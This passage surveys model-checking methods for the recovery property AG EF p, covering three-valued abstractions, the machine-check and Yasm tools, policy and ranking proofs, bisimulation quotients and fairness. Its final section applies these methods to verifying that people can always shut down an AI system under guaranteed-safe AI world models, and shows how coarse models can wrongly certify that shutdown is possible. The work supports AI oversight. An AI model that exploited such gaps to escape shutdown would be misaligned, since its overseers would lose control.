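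The game-based method never finishes on the timer. It starts with the groups "x = 0" and "x > 0". Only x = 1 has a step from the second group to the first, so the method separates it from the rest. Next it separates x = 2, then x = 3, and so on. The guarantee that refinement ends with a definite answer doesn't apply, because the timer has infinitely many states.

Refutation does not have this problem, because a finite model can refute AG EF p whenever it is false, even if the system has infinitely many states. If the formula is false, some finite path leads from an initial state to a trap. The model has a separate group for each state on the path before the trap and one group for all the traps, with the remaining states divided by whether p holds. The path then consists of must transitions, and the group of traps has no transitions to any other group.

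### When a finite abstraction exists

An abstraction framework is complete for a class of properties if, whenever such a property is true of a concrete system, some finite abstract model proves it. Dams and Namjoshi, among others, investigated which frameworks are complete. Shoham and Grumberg summarise the results:

| Abstract models | Complete for |
|---|---|
| May and ordinary must transitions | not for all mu-calculus properties |
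| May and hyper-must transitions | mu-calculus formulas with greatest fixpoints only |
| The same, with fairness conditions | the full mu-calculus |

The first row applies to more than long recoveries. Consider a system with a single infinite run, along which p switches between true and false without ever becoming periodic. "On some path, p ∨ ¬p holds forever" is trivially true. To prove it with ordinary must transitions, a finite model would need an infinite must path through states with definite labels. A finite model with such a path also has one that ends in a loop, where the labels repeat. The system's only run would have to match those labels, which is impossible because p never becomes periodic. With hyper-must transitions, two abstract states are enough, one for p and one for ¬p, because each guarantees a step into one or the other.

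AG EF p is outside the fragment in the second row because EF is a least fixpoint, so a loop in the finite model can't prove it. In the two-state model of the timer, "x > 0" has a hyper-must transition to the set containing "x = 0" and "x > 0". This guarantees a next step, but not that the timer ever leaves "x > 0".

A ranking function supplies the missing information. It assigns a natural number to each reachable state so that every state where p is false has a step to a state with a smaller number. Since a natural number can't decrease forever, following these steps must lead to p. For the timer, x is a ranking function. Whenever AG EF p is true, the distance d(c) is a ranking function, so one always exists. A ranking function also identifies a next step from each state where p is false, which gives a fixed recovery policy.

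A fairness condition adds this argument to the finite model by ruling out infinite paths that stay in "x > 0" and reduce x at every step. The ranking function justifies the condition because it shows that no concrete run can do this. With those paths excluded, the hyper-must transition from "x > 0" can be followed repeatedly until the timer reaches 0, so two abstract states are enough for a system with no bound on how long recovery takes.

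Dams and Namjoshi later proposed using automata as abstractions. According to Wei and colleagues, the two showed that tree automata, which accept or reject whole trees of possible behaviour, are more expressive than models with may and must transitions, even those with hyper-must transitions.

Completeness means only that a suitable finite model exists. Whether a recovery property holds is undecidable in general for programs with unbounded integers, so no algorithm can always find the model or its ranking function.

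Multi-step must transitions are another way to avoid the size limit. Such a transition from a to a′ guarantees that every concrete state in a has a path into a′, rather than a single step. Ball and colleagues call a′ "total reachable" from a in this case. Using these transitions to prove EF p is sound, because EF p doesn't restrict how long the path is or what happens along it. They can't be used to prove EX p, which concerns only the next step.

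If each transition may stand for up to m concrete steps, a model with k abstract states can prove recoveries of up to m(k − 1) steps. In the repair variant, every running state can reach o within two steps, so the two-state grouping proves AG EF *off* when m = 2. Without a limit on m, two states are also enough for the timer, because every positive number has a path to 0.

The work then shifts to justifying the transitions. For a small fixed m, a theorem prover can check m steps ahead, although the query grows with each step. For a transition that can take any number of steps, like the timer's from "x > 0" to "x = 0", proving that the path eventually reaches "x = 0" again requires a ranking function or another form of induction.

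## Tools that check recovery properties and what they have measured

Much of the work in three-valued refinement goes into restoring must transitions that disappear when a tool splits their target state. Onderka and Ratschan avoid the problem by splitting inputs instead of states. They circulated their method in 2024, published it at the VMCAI conference in 2026, and implemented it in a free tool called machine-check.

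### Simulating with unknown bits

The method applies to systems in which the current state and an input determine the next state, so any branching comes from the input.

We can write the no-repair variant of the override machine in this form with three state bits, *off*, *broken* and *phase*. State a1 is 000, a2 is 001, b is 010 and o is 100. There are two input bits. *stop* is 1 if the operator throws the switch, and *fault* is 1 if the channel is about to break. From a1, the machine goes to o if *stop* is 1. If *stop* is 0, it goes to b when *fault* is 1 and to a2 when *fault* is 0. From a2, it goes to o if *stop* is 1 and to a1 if *stop* is 0, regardless of *fault*. The inputs have no effect in b and o.

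In the abstract model, each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means "could be either". The tool builds this model by running the system on such values. For example, the next value of *off* is

$$\textit{off}\,' = \textit{off} \lor (\textit{stop} \land \neg\textit{broken})$$

An unknown bit X often makes the result unknown too, since 1 ∧ X is X. But 0 ∧ X is 0, so in state b, where *broken* is 1, the tool can compute that *off* stays 0 whatever the value of *stop*.

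At first, the tool leaves every input unknown. If the verdict is unknown, it picks an input bit in some abstract state and treats the values 0 and 1 separately there. On the no-repair variant, two such splits are enough, both in a1:

| Inputs distinguished in a1 | Next states (*off*, *broken*, *phase*) | AG EF *off* |
|---|---|---|
| none | XXX | unknown |
| *stop* | 100 if *stop* = 1; 0XX if *stop* = 0 | unknown |
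| *stop*, and *fault* if *stop* = 0 | 100, 010 or 001 | false |

In the last row, the model reaches 010, which steps only to itself on every input. This state is the trap b, so the formula is false, and the tool doesn't need to compute what a2 does with its inputs.

The repair variant needs a third input bit, *repair*, which takes the machine from b back to a1. Proving AG EF *off* takes more splits than refuting it did, because every reachable state must have a path to *off*. The tool must distinguish *stop* and *fault* in a1, *stop* in a2 and *repair* in b. That gives eight combinations of abstract state and input, compared with 32 concrete ones.

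Abstraction saves little on an example this small. It can even make the model larger, because n bits have 3ⁿ abstract values but only 2ⁿ concrete ones. The savings come from bits that can stay unknown. If the machine also stored a 32-bit sensor reading that had no effect on *off*, the tool could represent its more than four billion possible values with one row of X's.

### Why there is no separate must relation

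The method is sound under four conditions, which in words are:

1. The abstract initial state represents the concrete one.
2. If a label is true or false in an abstract state, it has the same value in every concrete state represented.
3. In each abstract state, the abstract inputs together cover every input the system could receive there.
4. If a concrete state and input belong to an abstract state and input, the concrete next state belongs to the abstract next state.

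Each abstract input must also represent at least one real input. If an abstract input leads from ŝ to t̂, then by the fourth condition, a real input it represents leads from any concrete state in ŝ into t̂, which makes the abstract step a must transition. The third and fourth conditions also ensure that every concrete step has a matching abstract step, so the model has all the may transitions it needs.

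Every step is thus both a may and a must transition, and only the labels can be unknown. The result is a partial Kripke structure, which Bruns and Godefroid check by running an ordinary model checker twice. Generalized model checking would therefore not give a definite answer for any AG EF p that comes out unknown here.

The abstract states can overlap. In the second row of the table, 0XX includes a2 and b, and its successor XXX includes every state of the machine. The overlap is harmless because a concrete state may correspond to several abstract states.

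### Monotone refinement and termination

Splitting an input replaces one abstract step with several more precise ones. Onderka and Ratschan prove that this refinement is monotone even when the model has no hyper-must transitions and does not keep old states. The proof requires that each new abstract input lie within an old one, that every old input contain at least one new one, and that more precise arguments never make the computed next state less precise.

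Every step of the refined model then lies within a step of the old model, and every old step contains at least one new step. The refined model therefore relates to the old one as a concrete system relates to its abstraction, so every definite verdict on the old model also holds for the refined one. In the cut-off variant with two off states, splitting the off group removed the must transition into it. Here the tool recomputes the next state for each part of the input instead of splitting a target directly, and each result comes with its own guaranteed step.

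The tool is also proven to terminate on finite systems, as long as every round makes some input or step more precise. It can make only finitely many splits before it is computing with the concrete system itself, so it must eventually give a definite answer. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes, since the last possible model is as large as the concrete one.

The limit on the length of recovery still applies, because each abstract step guarantees only one concrete step. In machine code, where each instruction is a step, an ordinary delay loop can take a thousand steps, and proving recovery through such a loop then requires more than a thousand abstract states.

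### What three-valued arithmetic can record

Simulating with unknown bits is only useful if arithmetic on them is fast and precise. *Abstraction-Based Machine-Code Program Verification* (Onderka, 2024) gives algorithms that compute the most precise three-valued result of an addition in time linear in the number of bits, and of a multiplication in quadratic time.

Even the most precise three-valued result can lose information. Suppose a three-bit number is 0X1, so it is either 1 or 3. Adding 1 gives 2 or 4, which are 010 and 100 in binary. The best three-valued description of both is XX0, which also includes 0 and 6. If p is "the number is 0", its label is then unknown, although neither real result is 0. Splitting the unknown input bit that produced the X removes the problem but adds another branch to the model.

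This representation suits microcontroller programs because, as Onderka observes, whether a property holds typically depends on one specific bit of an input port. If recovery depends on one button, only that button's bit must be known, and the other seven bits of the port can remain unknown. Relations between variables are harder to represent. For instance, two separate X's can't record that two unknown bits are always equal.

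### The experiments on AG EF (v = 0)

Onderka and Ratschan timed machine-check on the recovery property AG EF (v = 0), using artificial systems that keep a running maximum v of their input. A parameter controls how much irrelevant detail a system contains. These systems are convenient for testing because recovery depends only on whether v can be reset. Without a reset, v can never fall, so it cannot return to 0 after the first positive input, whereas a reset that is always available lets it return from any state.

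They compare three strategies. The naive one treats all inputs exactly from the start, so it uses no abstraction. The second leaves inputs unknown and splits them when necessary. The third also lets state bits *decay*, meaning the tool replaces computed bits with X until refinement shows it needs their exact values.

Irrelevant inputs make the naive strategy's state space grow exponentially, since each extra stored bit doubles the number of states. Leaving the inputs unknown stops this growth, because the stored bits are then unknown too. It doesn't help with a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at every step, because the counter doesn't depend on any input. All its bits stay known, so the simulation visits each of its values in turn. Decay also removes this source of growth if the counter doesn't affect the property.

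These experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works, but weak evidence of how it performs on real designs. The test systems were designed so that the extra detail is irrelevant, whereas a real program may use its counter to decide when recovery is possible. Onderka and Ratschan also didn't run other tools on the same systems, so we can't tell from the timings whether splitting inputs is faster than splitting states with hyper-must transitions, or than checking the concrete system with a good symbolic model checker.

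### A fault in machine code

The oscillator calibration program is a more realistic test. Onderka's thesis presents a simplified version for the AVR ATmega328P, the microcontroller on a popular Arduino board. The tool works on the compiled machine code together with a model of the processor.

The fault is that the final correction never reaches the output. This is easiest to see if the measured frequency is too high at every setting. The program then tries 10000000, 01000000 and so on down to 00000001. Its working copy ends as 00000000, but the output remains 00000001.

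The recovery property that fails is

$$AG\,EF\,(\textit{at start of main loop} \land \textit{output}=0)$$

Checking only that such a state is reachable would miss the fault, because the program is already in one before its first calibration. The outer AG exposes the fault because it requires such a state to be reachable from the states after a calibration too.

An over-approximation that leaves out the lowest output bit could hide the fault, as the two-state grouping hid the trap in the override machine. machine-check would treat the label as unknown and would have to refine the model.

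The property is also useful because the person writing it only has to notice that zero should remain a possible result, and doesn't need to know the right calibration value. A conventional specification could also catch the fault, for example by requiring the output to equal the working copy after each calibration, but the person writing it would have to anticipate that particular mistake.

Onderka also checked some toy programs and whether the stack could overflow in a factorial program. He describes the time and memory used as reasonable for simple programs. The results show that an abstraction-based tool can find a recovery fault in real machine code, but they don't include a large industrial program.

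machine-check is still in development, and bugs or design oversights are likely, according to the documentation of version 0.7.1. Version 0.6.0 extended the supported properties to the mu-calculus, and 0.6.1 fixed bugs in that support, so verdicts from 0.6.0 are worth rechecking. Errors in the processor model could also matter, because a proof about the program holds for the device only as far as the model is correct. In March 2024, the notes for the AVR model published with machine-check (2024) listed some unimplemented instructions and support only for general-purpose input and output pins.

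### Yasm

An earlier tool, Yasm, checks C programs using predicate abstraction. *Yasm* (Gurfinkel, Wei and Chechik, 2006) presents it as a tool for both verifying and refuting properties. *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?* (Gurfinkel and Chechik) explains how the tool works and shows that its abstraction preserves the full mu-calculus, which includes AG EF p.

Yasm gives each abstract transition one of four values. "True" means the transition is both possible and guaranteed, "unknown" means it is possible but not guaranteed, and "false" means it is impossible. The fourth value marks a transition that is guaranteed but not counted as possible. Yasm uses it for steps into wide states, which leave some predicates unspecified.

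For example, a program might contain the statement y = y − 1, with the predicates "y ≤ 2" and "x = 2". If y > 2 and x = 2, the predicates don't determine whether y ≤ 2 will hold next. The model therefore has an unknown transition for each possibility, and a guaranteed transition to the wide state that records only x = 2. These models are mixed transition systems. If the uncertainty prevents a verdict, Yasm adds the predicate that determines whether y ≤ 2 will hold, here "y ≤ 3".

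Yasm also uses the rule that a state can reach p if *all* its possible next states can. This is the improvement to the search for recoverable states described earlier, and Gurfinkel and Chechik give examples of programs where it helps. In one, a branch depends on whether x > 0, but both sides lead to the same line. A checker that follows guaranteed transitions one at a time can't prove that the line is reachable, because neither side of the branch is guaranteed. Yasm can prove it without any information about x. In another program, the conditions involve square roots and cubes, which are hard for a theorem prover. Yasm can ignore these conditions because the end of the program is reachable either way.

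Their example of a loop that counts down from 10 shows that long paths can require many predicates. To prove that the program can reach its end, refinement adds the predicates "x > 0", "x > 1" and so on up to "x > 10". Yasm saves some work by reusing the states that earlier rounds proved able to reach the end, but it still needs these predicates. The limit on the length of recovery therefore applies here too, and it would be a serious obstacle for a countdown from a million.

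Gurfinkel and Chechik tested Yasm on C programs based on examples distributed with BLAST, another software model checker:

| Program | Lines | Yasm predicates | Yasm time | BLAST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tlan | 6,885 | 3 | 15.4 s | 52 s |
| qpmouse | 4,065 | 2 | 2.5 s | 1 s |
| qpmouse, with error | 4,065 | 20 | 5.7 s | not reported |
| s3_srvr | 2,261 | 30 | 2.9 s | 16.6 s |
| s3_srvr.3 | 2,240 | 38 | 25.1 s | 152 s |

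The times come from a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4. Gurfinkel and Chechik give no BLAST result for the faulty program because the error paths BLAST reports are often infeasible. They treat BLAST as a baseline, not a direct competitor, because the two tools use very different techniques.

Every test asks whether an error condition is unreachable, which is an ACTL property, so an over-approximation is enough to prove it. *The software model checker BLAST* (Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues, 2007) describes BLAST as a tool for checking this kind of property, temporal safety. The benchmarks show that adding must information didn't make Yasm slow on programs of several thousand lines, but they don't test AG EF, which would rely much more on must transitions. The tested version of Yasm also lacked support for recursive functions, which was still in development.

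### Exact checkers

One-sided abstraction isn't a problem for a tool that checks the concrete state space exactly. For example, the directory fmtools.fyi (2025) lists LTSmin as a model checker for LTL, CTL and the mu-calculus. Such a tool can check AG EF p directly.

A tool that supports CTL accepts recovery properties, but the state space of a large chip or program may be too big for it to check them. To judge whether it can, we would need timings for recovery properties on designs of that size. Timings for "the error is unreachable" are a poor substitute, because checking that property doesn't require a backward search for states that can recover. The published measurements for Yasm and machine-check don't provide the timings we need, since Yasm's are for other properties and most of machine-check's are for small or artificial systems.

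For a small model, an exact check is usually the better choice. The override machine has four states, so abstracting it is useful only as an illustration. Even with a few million states, it makes sense to try an exact checker first and use abstraction if the checker runs out of memory. Exact results on small instances can also be used to test an abstraction-based tool before applying it to larger ones.

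### What to ask about a "verified" result

A claim that a tool verified AG EF p should be checked against the formula the tool was given, because some tools accept only safety properties or LTL and the user may have substituted a similar property. EF p requires only that the system can reach p from its initial state, not that p stays reachable afterward. AG AF p requires the system to always reach p eventually, which is too strong for a shutdown requirement. Checking only the first 50 steps doesn't establish the AG part unless a separate argument shows that every reachable state can be reached within 50 steps.

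It also matters how a tool guarantees EF. An exact checker uses concrete steps, Yasm uses guaranteed transitions, and machine-check uses steps that are guaranteed by construction. Checking an AG EF formula on an over-approximation and finding no counterexample doesn't prove the formula.

EF p is true if some sequence of values for all the inputs leads to a state where p holds. In the repair variant, the inputs include both the operator's switch and whether somebody mends the channel, so a true verdict doesn't mean that the operator alone can bring about recovery. As with the landing gear, a restart step that the modeller added for convenience can make the formula true by itself.

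Users can test a tool on systems for which the answer is known. The four variants of the override machine make a small test set, since AG EF *off* is false only for the no-repair variant. A sound tool may return "unknown" for any of them, but never the wrong definite answer. The test is more useful if the tool can be made to start from a coarse abstraction, since it may otherwise solve these tiny examples exactly and leave the abstraction untested.

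To test the tool, the user can add a reachable state to the real model where p is false and the only transition leads back to the same state. The verdict must then change to "false" or "unknown". If the tool still returns "true", it isn't checking the recovery property on the system it was given.

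## Proving recovery with a fixed policy or an exact quotient

A proof based on must transitions has to establish which steps every state in a group can take. There are two ways to avoid this. One is to choose a recovery policy and prove that it always works. The other is to merge only states that behave alike, so that a true or false result on the abstract model also holds for the concrete system.

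### A recovery policy as a witness

A recovery policy picks one or more of the available steps in each state where p is false. If every run that follows the policy from a reachable state reaches p, then AG EF p is true. The policy replaces the claim that some path reaches p with a claim about all paths under the policy, which an over-approximation can prove.

The proof has three parts:

1. Using all the system's steps, over-approximate the states that normal operation can reach.
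2. Check that the policy offers at least one real step from each of these states where p is false.
3. Keep only the policy's steps, over-approximate the resulting system, and check AF p from every state found in part 1.

For the repair variant of the override machine, a suitable policy goes from b to a1, and from a1 or a2 to o. In the three-state grouping, normal operation may reach all three groups. Under the policy, {b} steps only to {a1, a2}, {a1, a2} only to {o}, and {o} only to itself. Every path that follows the policy therefore reaches {o}, which proves AG EF *off*.

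Part 3 has to start from every reachable state. From a1, the policy switches the machine off immediately, so a check that started only there would never visit b and would succeed even in the no-repair variant, where b is a trap.

Part 2 prevents a different mistake. In the no-repair variant, b has no step to a1 or o, so this policy offers no step there. "Every run from b reaches *off*" is then true only because no run under the policy starts in b. An over-approximation can't be used for part 2, because it may include steps that b doesn't have. But checking part 2 is often easier than computing a must transition, because the policy names a particular step and a tool only has to confirm that it is available.

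### Removing a spurious loop

The same policy fails on the two-state grouping. Its step from b to a1 becomes a step from the running group to itself, so the abstract machine can stay in that group forever and AF *off* is false. In the concrete model, however, every run under the policy reaches o in at most two steps.

We can remove the loop by counting the steps left under the policy, which gives 2 in b, 1 in a1 and a2, and 0 in o. Every policy step from a running state lowers the count, so no run can stay in the running group forever, and two abstract states are therefore enough.

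The count is a ranking function for the policy. If d(s) is the count in state s, the condition to check is

$$p \text{ is false in } s \text{ and the policy allows } s \to t \;\Longrightarrow\; d(t) < d(s)$$

for every reachable s. This too is a universal claim, and it concerns only one step at a time. Since d can be arbitrarily large, the limit on how long a recovery a small must-based model can prove doesn't apply.

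Refinement can't invalidate a policy proof. When a tool splits the off group into {o1} and {o2}, the running group may lose its must transition. But every policy step into the old group still leads to one of the new groups, and *off* is true in both.

### What a failed policy means

If the check fails, AG EF p can still be true. In the repair variant, the policy "stay in b" never recovers from b, but another policy does. The abstraction may also be too coarse. In the sealed variant, the three-state grouping makes b look reachable, and no policy can recover from there. A refutation has to show that the system itself can reach a state from which no policy can recover.

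If AG EF p is true, a policy that works always exists, namely one that shortens the distance to p at each step. But it is hard to find such a policy without first computing all the distances.

### Provers that search for the policy

Beyene, Popeea and Rybalchenko (2016), in *Efficient CTL Verification via Horn Constraints Solving*, automate this search for programs with infinitely many states. One of their example programs alternates between two loops. In the first loop, as long as a variable w is at most 5, the program can either add 1 to w or leave the loop. The second loop lowers w to 2 if w is greater than 2. The property is AG EF(w ≥ 1), and w can start at any integer.

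If w starts at 0 and the program always leaves the first loop immediately, w stays at 0 forever, so AG AF(w ≥ 1) is false. But the program can stay in the loop until w reaches 1. This can take arbitrarily many steps, because w may start far below zero, so no finite model with one-step must transitions can prove AG EF(w ≥ 1).

The method turns the program and the formula into Horn constraints, which are implications between conditions that a solver has to find. Leaving out some auxiliary conditions, the constraints for this example are:

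$$\begin{aligned}
init(v) &\to inv_1(v)\\
inv_1(v)\land next(v,v') &\to inv_1(v')\\
inv_1(v) &\to inv_2(v)\\
inv_2(v)\land w<1 &\to \exists v'.\; next(v,v')\land inv_2(v')\land rank(v,v')
\end{aligned}$$

Here v is the current state, including the program location, and v′ is a next state. The first two lines make inv₁ contain every reachable state. The last line requires a next state that makes progress according to *rank*, which must not allow infinite chains. In this example, the program can stay in the first loop, and the amount still missing, 1 − w, falls by 1 on each round. (Each round has several steps, so *rank* also has to take the program location into account.)

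The solver, E-HSF, replaces "there is a next state" with a rule that picks one. If the program can choose between several branches, the rule selects one. If the program can set a variable to any value, the rule sets it to a linear expression in the current variables. The remaining constraints are universal, and an ordinary Horn solver tries to satisfy them. If this fails, E-HSF turns the counterexample into a restriction on the rule and tries again. It keeps all earlier restrictions, so it can correct a bad choice without repeating it.

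Cook and Koskinen had already proposed reducing existential claims to universal ones by restricting the program's states. According to Beyene and colleagues, that method can commit to a bad restriction early and then fail to find a proof. They compared E-HSF with a later tool by Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman. These are the times for proving formulas that combine AG with EF:

| Program | Lines | Formula | E-HSF | Cook and colleagues |
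|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows fragment 1 | 29 | AG(p → EF q) | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Windows fragment 3 | 370 | AG(p → EF q) | 0.7 s | 6.8 s |
| Windows fragment 5 | 43 | AG EF p | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| PostgreSQL archiver | 70 | AG EF p | 0.3 s | 2.0 s |

E-HSF took 48 seconds over all formulas and their negations, and the other tool took 149. Beyene and colleagues compared the tools on only 22 of the 28 benchmark programs, leaving out those on which the outcomes differed. The results show that automated search for a policy works on real recovery properties, but the programs are short, and linear rules and ranking functions were enough for all of them.

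*CTL\* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses* (Carelli and Grumberg, 2024) extends the approach to all of CTL\*, using the same kind of constraints, and also uses them to synthesise programs. *T2* (Brockschmidt, Cook and colleagues, 2015) describes a prover that reduces temporal properties to repeated safety checks on modified versions of the program. The prover can handle a stronger form of recovery, in which every reachable state has a path along which some event happens infinitely often, but its procedure for CTL\* is incomplete.

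A CTL tool's test results may be only weak evidence that it can verify recovery. *Computation Tree Logic Guided Program Repair* (2025) evaluates its analyser on 13 real bugs, but every property tested has the form AF p or AG(p → AF q). These formulas quantify only over all paths and, unlike AG EF p, have LTL equivalents, so the analyser could be compared with an LTL tool.

### Merging only states that behave alike

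Without a policy, one can look for a smaller model that satisfies the same formulas as the original. Grumberg calls this strong preservation, as opposed to weak preservation, where only true results carry over to the original.

Bisimulation, the two-way version of simulation, guarantees strong preservation. Related states have the same labels, and each can match every step of the other with a step to a related state.

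Merging related states gives a quotient in which all states in a group satisfy the same CTL and CTL\* formulas. For any two groups, either every state in the first has a step into the second or none does, so every may transition in the quotient is also a must transition.

The usual way to compute the smallest quotient is partition refinement. It starts by grouping states with the same labels. It then splits any group in which some states can step into a given group and others can't, until no more splits are needed. In the no-repair variant, it makes the same two splits as the game-based method, first separating b from the other running states and then a1 from a2. The quotient has four states, as many as the concrete machine, so no states have merged.

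The formula EX AG ¬*off* is true in a1 and false in a2, so a1 and a2 are not bisimilar, but AG EF *off* is false in both. Bisimulation preserves every CTL formula, including many the user doesn't intend to check.

### Ignoring how many steps something takes

AG EF p doesn't depend on how many steps a recovery takes. *Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe et al., 2025) therefore uses a weaker relation, stutter-insensitive bisimulation. Two related states must have paths through the same sequence of groups, but the paths may spend different numbers of steps in each group. This relation preserves all CTL\* formulas without the "next" operator, so AG EF p holds in the abstract model exactly when it holds in the original system.

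In the no-repair variant, a1 and a2 can now share a group, because a2 can reach b through a1. In the repair variant, all three running states can share a group, because b can reach o through a1 and each can also keep running forever.

| Variant | States in bisimulation quotient | States in stutter-insensitive quotient |
|---|---|---|
| No-repair | 4 | 3 |
| Repair | 4 | 2 |
| Cut-off | 2 | 2 |

The sealed variant keeps four states under either relation, even though only two are reachable, because the definitions don't depend on the initial state.

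The two-state quotient of the repair variant is the same graph as its existential abstraction. An existential abstraction alone doesn't justify trusting a "true" for AG EF *off*, but the proof that the grouping is a stutter-insensitive bisimulation does. That proof fails for the no-repair variant, where b can't reach o.

This proof also uses a ranking function. If s can leave its group in one step but a related state t can't, t must have a step inside the group that brings it closer to a matching exit. For s = a1 and t = b in the repair variant, the step from b to a1 lowers the distance to o from 2 to 1.

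Abate and colleagues' algorithm learns the groups from examples. One component proposes a decision tree that sorts states into groups, together with ranking functions. A constraint solver then looks for two states in the same group that violate the conditions. If it finds such a pair, the first component proposes a new tree that handles it. If no such pair exists, the grouping is correct for the entire system, and an ordinary model checker can check the finite quotient.

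On a clock-synchronisation protocol with 250 million states, the algorithm took about 0.7 seconds on average. The model checker nuXmv, using binary decision diagrams, took 57 seconds for a safety property and exceeded the 500-second limit for a liveness property, both of which are properties of all paths. Abate and colleagues also report that their prototype outperformed T2, the only other tool they knew of for checking branching-time properties of infinite, non-deterministic systems.

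The method doesn't work for systems that have no finite quotient of this kind. It also requires a fixed limit on the number of next states from each state. The timer from the discussion of refinement has no such limit, because at 0 it can take any natural number as its next value. It has a two-state stutter-insensitive quotient, with the groups "x = 0" and "x > 0", but this algorithm can't compute it.

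### Preserving only the operators in the formula

Another way to get a smaller model is to choose in advance which formulas it must preserve. In *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, Ranzato and Tapparo start with a set of basic facts and operators, then refine the abstraction until it is exact for every formula built from them. An abstraction is exact for an operator if applying the operator to any set of states the abstraction can represent gives another such set.

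AG EF *off* uses the operators EF and AG. In the no-repair variant, EF applied to {o} gives {a1, a2, o}. The two-state grouping can't represent this set, so b needs its own group. With the three-state grouping, EF and AG always produce unions of the three groups, so no further split is needed. Bisimulation also has to be exact for EX. EX applied to {b} gives {a1, b}, which separates a1 from a2.

Ranzato and Tapparo prove that a coarsest exact abstraction exists for every choice of operators, although it doesn't always divide the states into disjoint groups. For some choices, no transition system on the groups gives the right verdicts, but a more general abstract evaluation does.

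### When to use which

A policy is the better choice if the designers already know how the system should recover, as they often do for a reset line or an off switch. It also suits long recoveries and infinite systems, and it can later serve as an operating procedure. But someone has to find the policy, and if it fails, recovery may still be possible another way.

An exact quotient can both prove and refute a recovery property, and it is useful for checking many formulas on the same system. But computing one by ordinary partition refinement requires processing the entire state space. If that is feasible and only one recovery property matters, checking AG EF p on the concrete system is simpler. For a single property, quotients are therefore most useful when an algorithm like Abate and colleagues' can find a small one without visiting every state.

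### Replacing EF with AF

Checking AG AF p on an over-approximation is a sound way to prove AG EF p without either method, because if every path reaches p, then some path does. But AG AF *off* is false in every variant of the override machine, even those where AG EF *off* is true, because the machine can keep running. A policy proof avoids this problem by requiring AF p only while the policy is in use.

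Fairness assumptions seem to offer another approach, by excluding runs on which the system can repeatedly do something but never does. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) connects AG EF to strong fairness, which requires that every step available infinitely often along a run also occurs infinitely often. In a finite system, AG EF p is true if and only if p holds infinitely often on every strongly fair run.

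Suppose that AG EF p is true. The system is finite, so a fair run visits some state infinitely often. If this state is n steps from p, it has a step to a state n − 1 steps away. Because the run is fair, it takes this step infinitely often, and so visits the closer state infinitely often. Applying this argument n times shows that p holds infinitely often. If AG EF p is false, a fair run can reach a state from which p is unreachable.

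Van Glabbeek and Höfner state their theorem for runs that reach p at least once, but the equivalence requires p to recur. If a system starts in a p-state and then always falls into a trap, every run reaches p at least once, but AG EF p is false.

The equivalence doesn't hold for all infinite systems. For example, a counter that can always either go up by 1 or return to 0 satisfies AG EF(x = 0), but the run 0, 1, 2, 3, … never returns to 0. This run is still strongly fair, because it visits each state only once and so no step is available infinitely often.

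Even in a finite system, the equivalence doesn't show that real runs are fair. Van Glabbeek and Höfner give the example of Bob, who keeps phoning Alice. Under strong fairness she eventually answers, but in reality she may never want to talk to him.

### Why the fairness shortcut fails under abstraction

On the two-state abstraction of the no-repair variant, the running group can step to itself or to {o}. A strongly fair abstract run can't stay in the running group forever, because the step to {o} is always available. So *off* recurs on every fair abstract run, and the shortcut returns "true", although AG EF *off* is false on the concrete model. The concrete run that goes from a1 to b and stays there is fair, since b has no other step. But the check excludes it because its abstract counterpart stays in the running group and is therefore unfair.

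Ultes-Nitsche and Wolper's *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* describes the same problem for a server that answers each request with a result or a rejection. In the correct version, a locked resource can always become free again, so another result is always possible. In the faulty version, a locked resource stays locked forever. If the abstraction hides everything except requests, results and rejections, both versions have the same abstract model.

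They show that such an abstraction can be trusted if it is "weakly continuation-closed", meaning that after any concrete behaviour, some abstract continuation leads to a point from which the abstract and concrete systems have the same possible futures. The two-state grouping meets this condition in the repair variant. It fails in the no-repair variant because, after the channel breaks, the abstract machine can still switch off but the concrete one can't.

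The fairness assumption can also be abstracted safely. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) summarises a method by Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi for assumptions of the form "if q holds infinitely often, so does r". In the abstract model, q counts as true in a group of concrete states only if it holds in *every* state in the group, while r counts as true if it holds in at least one.

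For the override machine, let q be "the machine can step directly to o" and r be *off*. In the no-repair and repair variants, q is false in b, so it doesn't count as true in the running group. The assumption then no longer excludes the run that stays in this group forever, so the wrong proof fails. In the cut-off variant, q holds in all three running states, so the proof succeeds. But a tool has to check that every running state can step to o, which is the condition for a must transition.

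## Applying this to coarse world models and shutdown requirements

The requirement that people can always shut down an AI system has the form AG EF *off*. Checking it requires a model of the system and its surroundings, and any such model leaves out most of the detail. The guaranteed-safe AI approach set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) depends on models of this kind.

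### What guaranteed-safe AI asks of a world model

The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification. This evidence can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and it holds only relative to the world model.

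Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every potential future effect that matters to the specification and, if feasible, to over-approximate these effects. It can leave out everything else. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, but it must be detailed enough to express the specification.

A model can meet that last condition and still be too coarse for a shutdown requirement. The two-state grouping of the override machine expresses *off* exactly, but it can't distinguish the no-repair variant from the repair variant because it doesn't record whether the override channel works. Requiring the model to include everything that matters to the specification would bring in the channel, but only if the modeller knows in advance how shutdown can fail.

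Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no world model. Levels 1 to 3 are black-box simulators, learned causal models, and causal models that human experts have audited. Level 4 uses formally verified "sound abstractions" of physical laws, and Level 5 requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

The top two levels cause problems for recovery properties. In some possible worlds the override channel breaks and nobody can repair it, so AG EF *off* can't hold at Level 5 unless the specification excludes those worlds. At Level 4, the definition of a sound abstraction requires, roughly, that the model's steps cover every real step, which for ordinary transitions is the may condition. The definition has no counterpart to the must condition, so a Level 4 model can contain a way to switch the machine off that doesn't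 exist in reality. A modeller can add guaranteed steps, but the definition doesn't require them.

The result also depends on how people are modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing them by a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification for each one. AG EF *off* can then fail for an operator who never touches the switch, even though the switch works. If the modeller instead puts all human choices into one graph, any of them can satisfy EF, including a passer-by pulling out the plug. Neither check shows whether the operator can switch the machine off regardless of what everyone else does.

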